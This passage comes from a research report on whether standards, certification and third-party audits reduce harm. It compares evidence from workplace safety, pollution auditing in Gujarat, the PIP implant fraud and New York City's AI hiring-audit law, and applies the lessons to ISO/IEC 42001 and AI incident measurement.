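Fatal accidents, however, were more common at certified companies, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees compared with 0.05 at the rest. Most of that gap came from mining and manufacturing. Deaths at work are rare, so a few accidents could account for much of the gap.

The Spanish study compares companies at a single point in time, so it cannot show what changed after certification. More than a third of the companies reported having OHSAS 18001, which seems high for a sample that included 1,427 companies with fewer than ten employees. Some managers may have counted other safety arrangements as OHSAS 18001, although the researchers checked answers against outside data where they could.

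The American and Spanish findings on selection can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. Workplaces in dangerous industries may seek more certificates than those in safe ones, while within each industry the safer workplaces may apply first. Simple comparisons across industries would then make certification look less effective than it is, while comparisons within an industry would make it look more effective.

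*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets. Safety improved significantly after certification, and it improved more where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one step quickly affects the next. This is plausible, since written procedures and clear responsibilities are more useful when no single employee can see the whole process.

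### A quality standard and its side effects

ISO 9001 is about the quality of products and services, so any effect on injuries is a by-product. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, followed nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, jobs and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

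*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* instead used national data from 92 countries for 1993 to 2012. A 1 per cent increase in ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04 per cent lower rate of workplace injuries, so doubling a country's certificates would correspond to a rate about 3 per cent lower. The link was stronger in countries with weak legal protection for workers. National figures cannot show whether the certified companies became safer, and a country with more certificates may also have modernised its factories in other ways.

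The 20 per cent estimate for the safety standard is much larger than either of these results. The studies used different methods and samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a management system works better on the harm it was designed for. An information security certificate would therefore probably do little about a biased scoring model.

### The environment and information security

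ISO 14001 is the international standard for environmental management. In 2005 the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared emissions at more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Facilities certified to the standard cut their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers accounted for past emissions and compliance. Much other research relies on what managers report about their own companies. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues consider such reports less reliable than third-party data, because managers tend to describe their projects as successes.

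Selection is a serious problem here too. The same researchers cite a study of 3,152 North American car industry suppliers, in which companies that had to report toxic releases were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification. They also cite their own work on the EU's environmental management scheme, which found adoption six times more intense in sectors with a greater environmental impact. A buyer may therefore learn from a certificate that a company is in a polluting business, but little about how well it controls the pollution.

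No study appears to have measured whether companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001 suffer fewer security breaches than comparable uncertified companies. Such a study would be difficult because data theft, unlike a workplace injury, can go unnoticed for months, and the law does not require companies to report every breach. A company that improves its monitoring after certification could also record more breaches even though it had become more secure.

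### When practice does not follow the paperwork

Decoupling happens when an organisation adopts a formal structure without changing what its employees do. A factory might write a procedure for machine guards, train its staff to describe it to auditors, and leave the guards off whenever production is behind schedule. It would have the documents it needs for a certificate, but it would have as many accidents as before.

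Researchers mostly attribute decoupling to outside pressure. A company watched by customers, regulators or campaigners gains from looking responsible, and a certificate is a quick way to do that. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite a survey of 136 businesses in five European countries, in which a better corporate image was among the main reasons for adopting a certified safety system. This pressure is greatest where the risks are greatest, so the companies with the most to fix may also have the strongest motive to get certified without changing how they work.

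Pressure does not always have this effect. In a 2006 study of certified suppliers in China, Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor found that suppliers implemented ISO 9000 more thoroughly when customers cared about it, checked on them and were likely to punish failure. Customers who only ask for a copy of the certificate don't give suppliers that incentive. Commitment inside the company also matters, particularly from senior managers and the employees who have to follow the procedures.

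Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that decoupling may explain their weak results, but they inferred this from accident rates and did not observe what companies did after certification. The American results indicate that decoupling is far from universal, since purely symbolic adoption would not have produced a 20 per cent fall in injuries. That average could still include some workplaces that improved a great deal and others that changed nothing.

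### A trial of who pays the auditor

Auditors are supposed to notice when a company's practice differs from its paperwork, but the company usually chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether this matters in a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and sent a report to the pollution regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about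 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a new system and left the others in the old one.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it negotiates | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings |
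| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

To measure false reporting, the researchers also had engineers repeat the auditors' readings at plants in the usual system. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings.

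Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the same firms could do honest work when they were rewarded for it. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of auditors' particulate readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' checks.

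Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters faced the greatest risk from an honest report. A few plants with very high readings also affected the average, and giving them less weight reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

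The trial compared two ways of auditing, so it does not show how much audits reduce pollution compared with no audits. Duflo and colleagues also introduced the changes as a package, so they could not test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

The safeguards for auditors in Gujarat resemble those for ISO certification bodies, and the researchers name ISO 14001 among the schemes with the same conflict of interest. But the Gujarat regulator could act on the audit reports, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. A company that fails an ISO audit risks losing only its certificate and the customers who require one.

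### What the PIP certificate missed

Until 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants, some of which ruptured unusually often. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality system under EU device law, which allowed PIP to put the CE marking on its implants.

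TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. It never inspected business records or had implants tested. PIP could therefore show the auditors approved gel and matching documents, then go back to using industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported ruptures.

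A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to examine records, test devices or make surprise visits, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the products. The AI Act is less strict, because Annex VII requires notified bodies to audit a provider's quality system periodically and allows them to run further tests, but does not require unannounced visits. A dishonest provider could document one set of training data and use another. An auditor could look for this by comparing the documentation with data licences and computing bills, just as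 checking invoices might have exposed PIP.

PIP committed fraud, which most certified companies do not. But an honest company can have a similar problem if nobody checks the product and its managers believe that employees follow a procedure.

### Adding a second standard or regulator

No study appears to have measured how adding a second or third standard affects harm. Studies of companies with several certificates mostly rely on managers' accounts of how they combined the systems and what they think they gained. These accounts can show whether a combined system saves paperwork, but not whether it prevents more injuries than a single standard would.

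The 20 per cent reduction found in the OHSAS 18001 research could be partly the effect of adding a standard to an existing system. Many certified workplaces probably already had another certificate, because compatibility with ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 was one of OHSAS 18001's main attractions. To test this, researchers would have to compare workplaces that added OHSAS 18001 to ISO 9001 with similar ones that kept ISO 9001 alone. The slight fall in injuries among ISO 9001 adopters also suggests that a second standard adds more if it covers a harm the first largely leaves out.

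There is better evidence on companies that answer to several regulators, though it concerns costs. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) studied US listed companies using the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. In the 2022 version, they used software to sort the journal's text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, then calculated each agency's share of the words on each topic. A topic's fragmentation is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. It is zero if one agency writes all the text, and 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375 if one agency writes 75 per cent and another writes 25 per cent.

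They then weighted each topic by its share of a company's annual report. A bank that writes mainly about topics shared by many agencies gets a high score, even if it has only one line of business.

Companies with higher fragmentation scores had higher overhead costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. Fragmentation also discouraged new companies from entering an industry and made small ones more likely to leave. The effect on overheads was modest, with a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation linked to a rise of 3.8 per cent of a standard deviation in overhead costs relative to assets. The researchers controlled for the amount of regulation, so the result is not simply due to some industries having more rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* also reports higher costs, along with wider disagreement among analysts about companies'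 earnings.

The costs came partly from duplicated requirements but more from inconsistent ones, and were significantly lower when agencies wrote documents together. This supports joint work such as the guidance on medical devices and AI. It also suggests that removing contradictions between the AI Act and other laws would help companies more than removing repetition.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues did not measure harm to the public. A second regulator that raises a company's costs may also catch a danger that the first overlooked, and the benefit could outweigh the cost. Their findings also concern mandatory rules from government agencies, whereas a company can drop a voluntary standard. ISO's shared clause structure also removes some of the inconsistency between its standards.

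### What AI shares with these fields

| Feature | Older fields | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the harm | Injuries are fairly easy to count, and the US government surveys them | No comparable official survey of harm from AI |
| Noticing the harm | An injured worker knows what happened | A rejected loan applicant may not know that the tool was wrong |
| Measuring performance | Engineers can repeat an emissions reading | Experts may disagree on which fairness measure to use |
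| Stability | A factory's machines change slowly | A provider can update a model between yearly audits |
| Who bears the cost | The employer shares the cost of injuries; neighbours bear most of the cost of pollution | Applicants, patients and others outside the company bear much of it |
| Who pays the certifier | The audited company | The audited company |

The workplace safety results may apply less well to AI because employers have their own reasons to make a safety system work. They lose working time and may pay higher insurance premiums when their workers are hurt. A bank loses much less when its scoring tool wrongly refuses an applicant. In that respect an AI system is more like a polluting plant than a dangerous workplace, and the Gujarat results are the better guide. They suggest that the auditor's independence, repeated measurements and a regulator that acts on the results may matter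 more than the management system's documents.

Lo and colleagues found that certification brought larger safety gains in complex, tightly coupled operations, which gives some reason for optimism about AI. Many AI systems depend on data, models and software from several suppliers, and an error in one can quickly spread to the rest. The comparison is loose, because a manufacturer can usually trace a fault to a machine or a step in the process, while a developer may not know why a model made a particular mistake.

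Researchers could make some of the missing measurements by sending matched test applications to certified and uncertified lenders, changing only a detail such as the applicant's name, and comparing the refusals. They could repeat the test after each lender's next audit, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

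## Do AI standards and audits reduce harm, or mainly produce documents?

Most studies of AI standards and audits examine documents, such as published bias reports or records of which clauses a company met, and show little about whether harm has fallen. The closest thing to a large real-world test is a New York City law on hiring algorithms, but its design makes any effect on discrimination almost impossible to measure.

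### What a good test would need

A good test of whether an AI standard reduces harm would measure an outcome that matters to the people affected, such as how many qualified applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejects. Like the best studies of older standards, it would also need the date each company adopted the standard and a comparison group of similar companies that had not adopted it.

Studies of hiring tools also need a comparison group. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment service, whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and send shortlists to employers. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, before she audited the service. If the city had introduced yearly audits in 2019, a simple before-and-after comparison would have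 made the later improvement look like their effect.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and race, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The city sets no pass mark, so it relies on applicants to avoid biased tools and on employers to choose fairer ones.

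For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, may not know about the law or may still be looking for an auditor. Others may have commissioned an audit and kept it private, sent notices by email, or posted the documents where the students could not find them.

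An employer may also have decided that the law does not cover its tool. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Galdón-Clavell describes the 391 as covered employers, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of them the law covered.

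When the researchers contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that the law was making employers cautious. Whether dropping the tools helped applicants depends on what replaced them, because human recruiters can discriminate too and the law does not require anyone to audit recruiters.

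The published results probably make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that the researchers collected were below 0.8, the benchmark in US federal guidelines. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. That choice could be rational, because the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation, whereas a bad result could serve as evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. If published ratios rose over time, nobody could tell whether discrimination had fallen or employers had become more selective about what they published.

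### What the audits leave out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. This is compatible with the earlier result, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low ratio is enough to count it among the 53 per cent.

Their more serious finding is that 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio would be 0.75 if the tool had rejected them all (45 of 120 women selected) and 1.08 if it had selected them all (65 of 120).

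When the researchers applied this calculation to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This assumes that the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

The law allows an audit to use test data instead of data on real applicants when the employer has too little of its own, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on test data. In one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. A calculation based on random scores can satisfy a requirement to publish a ratio without revealing anything about the tool.

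The documents also lack information that researchers need to evaluate the law itself. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of the tool's first use in 86 per cent of the audits, although the law requires employers to disclose it. They could not identify the job in 62 per cent.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide unequal treatment. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply for each of two jobs. For one job, the tool recommends 60 white and 42 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. For the other, it recommends 50 from each group. The pooled ratio is 92 to 110, or 0.84, so the tool looks acceptable.

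Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. The pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.90. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. A quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions. If the tools had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most selected group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have passed.

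These data end in December 2022, before the New York law applied, so they cannot show its effect. However, they show that a tool can pass a pooled audit and still disadvantage a group in particular jobs.

The Barcelona service had a similar problem. Overall, men and women had almost the same outcomes, but in the middle salary range women were shortlisted at 0.79 times the rate of men. The records included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. An audit under the New York law would not cover age, and it would examine the search platform but not the staff who choose the search terms. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which carries out audits, so she stands to benefit from broader ones, but the absence of older candidates is a strong argument for them.

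### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department depended on complaints, but three-quarters of the staff's test calls about hiring tools never reached it.

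According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also gives auditors little direction on how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

New York's experience is therefore poor evidence against audits in general. The city required a narrow audit with no pass mark, gave employers broad discretion and did little enforcement. In the Indian trial of pollution auditors, by contrast, pollution was lower with independent checks and a regulator that could punish the worst polluters.

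Researchers could still run a better test by using a vendor's records to compare jobs in New York with similar jobs elsewhere, before and after July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. That is a different question from whether audits make the tools fairer, but the study could collect data that would help to answer both.

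### Benefits reported for ISO/IEC 42001

The evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 is thinner. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies, in logistics and clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations implemented the standard. It gives no sample sizes and does not explain who reported the gains or how the studies measured them. Its summary may also not be fully reliable, since the paper lists five functions for the NIST AI RMF, which has four.

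Even well-measured gains in reputation and trust would be weak evidence of less harm, because a certificate can impress customers without any change to the AI system. Gains in resilience would be better evidence if resilience means fewer or shorter failures, but the summary does not define it. The account of the logistics company by Reyero Lobo and colleagues includes no measure of harm either.

Certification companies make stronger claims. Bureau Veritas, which sells ISO 42001 certification, promises "fewer operational incidents" on its page *ISO 42001:2023*. To support that claim, it would need incident counts for certified companies and comparable uncertified ones.

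Results are also likely to vary between organisations. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* notes that ISO/IEC 42001 raises ethical concerns such as fairness but leaves the difficult value judgements to organisations. Certification could therefore reduce wrongful refusals at a bank that sets a strict limit on them but change nothing at a bank with a loose one.

### What a finding of conformity would have missed at Cruise

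In October 2023, a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, then pulled over in a programmed manoeuvre with the pedestrian still underneath. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) uses the case to show what an ISO/IEC 42001 audit records and what it leaves out. Cruise could not have held a certificate at the time, because the standard came out two months later.

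The researchers turned clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 audit questions. An assessor answers each question from the evidence, as in an ordinary audit. The assessor then records which part of the system the answer concerns, how mature the practice is, how mature it should be given the risk, and what to do next.

Public records of the accident were enough to answer 51 of the 159 questions. Fifty of those answers showed a failure to meet the standard, which is unsurprising because accident reports concentrate on what went wrong. The weaknesses fell into four main areas.

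| Area | What went wrong | What the method recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Incomplete communication and incident reporting | Controls on disclosure, accountability and review |
| Perception | The taxi did not keep track of the pedestrian underneath it | Tests of perception in a wider range of situations |
| Decision-making | The taxi pulled over instead of staying still | Tests of the control software and a safe way to remain stopped |
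| Human supervision | Remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre ended | More time, and a confirmation step before the taxi moves again |

An ordinary list of audit findings would not separate these areas so clearly. Surve and colleagues rated a failure under the communication clause and another under the operational control clause as equally serious, although the first calls for better reporting and the second for different software. Even if an auditor had found that Cruise met both clauses, that would not have shown how the taxi behaved with a person underneath it, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a test of that.

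The researchers also tried the method on an invented maker of mobile robots. The company met the standard on 143 of 159 questions, or 90 per cent, but seven of its failures were major, so it would not have qualified for a certificate. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers, or 34 per cent, had strong evidence of monitoring, improvement and coordination between parts of the system. Under other scoring rules, that share ranged from 22 to 46 per cent. The researchers invented the company and set the thresholds themselves, so these figures do not show how common the problem is.

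The Cruise exercise benefits from hindsight, since the same reports supplied both the failures and the explanation. It did not test whether independent assessors would agree, or whether a company using the method would have fewer accidents.

### Why incident databases cannot settle the question

One could compare the number of incidents at certified and uncertified companies, but public databases are poorly suited to this. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident covers only harm that has occurred. Sidhu and colleagues point out that databases also need a rule for counting repeated failures. If one model gives the same dangerous advice to 500 people, the database could record one incident or 500.

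Incident records depend on who notices and reports a failure. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and ranks contributors to encourage more submissions. A well-known developer's mistake is therefore more likely to appear than a similar mistake at a small lender, and the total can rise because volunteers become more active. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely used system for recording near misses, unlike some older high-risk industries.

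These databases are still useful for learning how AI fails. Muhammad and colleagues used more than 1,200 records from the AI Incident Database to sort failures into 29 groups. But the databases leave out systems that ran without incident, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Comparing certified companies with others would also require a reliable list of certificate holders, and nobody appears to publish even the total number.

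A serious incident at one certified developer would be weak evidence that certification fails to reduce harm. The certificate might not cover the system involved, and certification could make incidents less common without preventing all of them. If it cut the share of developers with a serious incident each year from 5 to 4 per cent, a fifth fewer would have one, but about two in every 50 certified developers still would. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 6,700 certified developers and as many uncertified ones. Frequent outcomes, such as wrongful refusals, are therefore more practical to study than rare disasters.

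### The argument over paperwork

Supporters of standards and audits argue that producing documents makes an organisation find out what it is doing. It has to look for its AI systems before it can list them, and choose a responsible person before it can name one. Staff at the Barcelona service did not record the search terms they used, why they rejected a candidate or whom the platform had filtered out. Records would have let someone trace where a group disappeared from the process, although they would not have made the searches fair.

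Outside reviews may add pressure to follow the documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses reviews of the policies in which developers of the most capable models describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies had published such a policy by May 2025. The paper cites evidence from other fields that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers.

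Compliance work can also take people away from testing. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews use the time of staff and managers, and that some of that time is needed however small the review is. If a small developer's only test engineer spends ten hours of a 40-hour week preparing evidence for auditors, the company loses a quarter of its testing time, unless the evidence consists of tests the engineer would have run anyway. The companies that complained to interviewers about compliance costs gave estimates of money and time, which do not show that testing suffered.

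Critics also argue that audits can make a product look safer than it is, which some call "audit washing". Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that used only test data and had a dashboard showing every result in green. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no bias influenced its screening, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. An applicant or customer who trusts such a document may be worse off than one who knows that nobody has tested the tool.

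Standards and audits can reduce harm or mainly produce documents, depending largely on what the documents must contain. A company can write a fairness policy without examining its model, but it has to run a test to honestly report error rates for each group. Requiring test results, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, is therefore more likely to reduce harm than requiring another policy, though it also costs more.

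### Proposals to tie audits to tests

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a developer follows its safety policy, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the policy is good enough. A developer that fully follows a weak policy could pass a compliance review. Their most basic compliance review uses material such as public documents and organisation charts, while the most thorough adds internal reports, staff interviews and technical evidence from monitoring systems and code. The six companies that agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 face the same choice. The paper names METR, which evaluates AI models, as a possible reviewer, and METR employs at least one of the paper's contributors, but the distinction between compliance and adequacy does not depend on who does the review.

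For hiring tools, Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring impact ratios for each position. This would expose differences that pooled data hide, but the results are unstable when a position has few applicants. If a tool selects 10 of 20 white applicants and 8 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.8. Rejecting one more Black applicant would lower it to 0.7. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race, and an auditor would need a similar rule, perhaps one that combines similar jobs at the same employer.

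Galdón-Clavell calls for continuous monitoring of the whole hiring process, including human decisions. Surve and colleagues would use audit findings to decide where a company needs technical work such as security testing or checks of control software. New York's enforcement department has agreed to use interviews and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools, according to DLA Piper. A demonstration shows how a tool works, but an inspector would still need applicants' results to find bias.

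Gerchick and colleagues propose changes that would cost much less. Employers would submit every audit to a public repository, keep old versions available, and state the tool's version, its first date of use and the period the data cover. These records alone would not make any tool fairer, but researchers would have the adoption dates that most of New York's audits omit.
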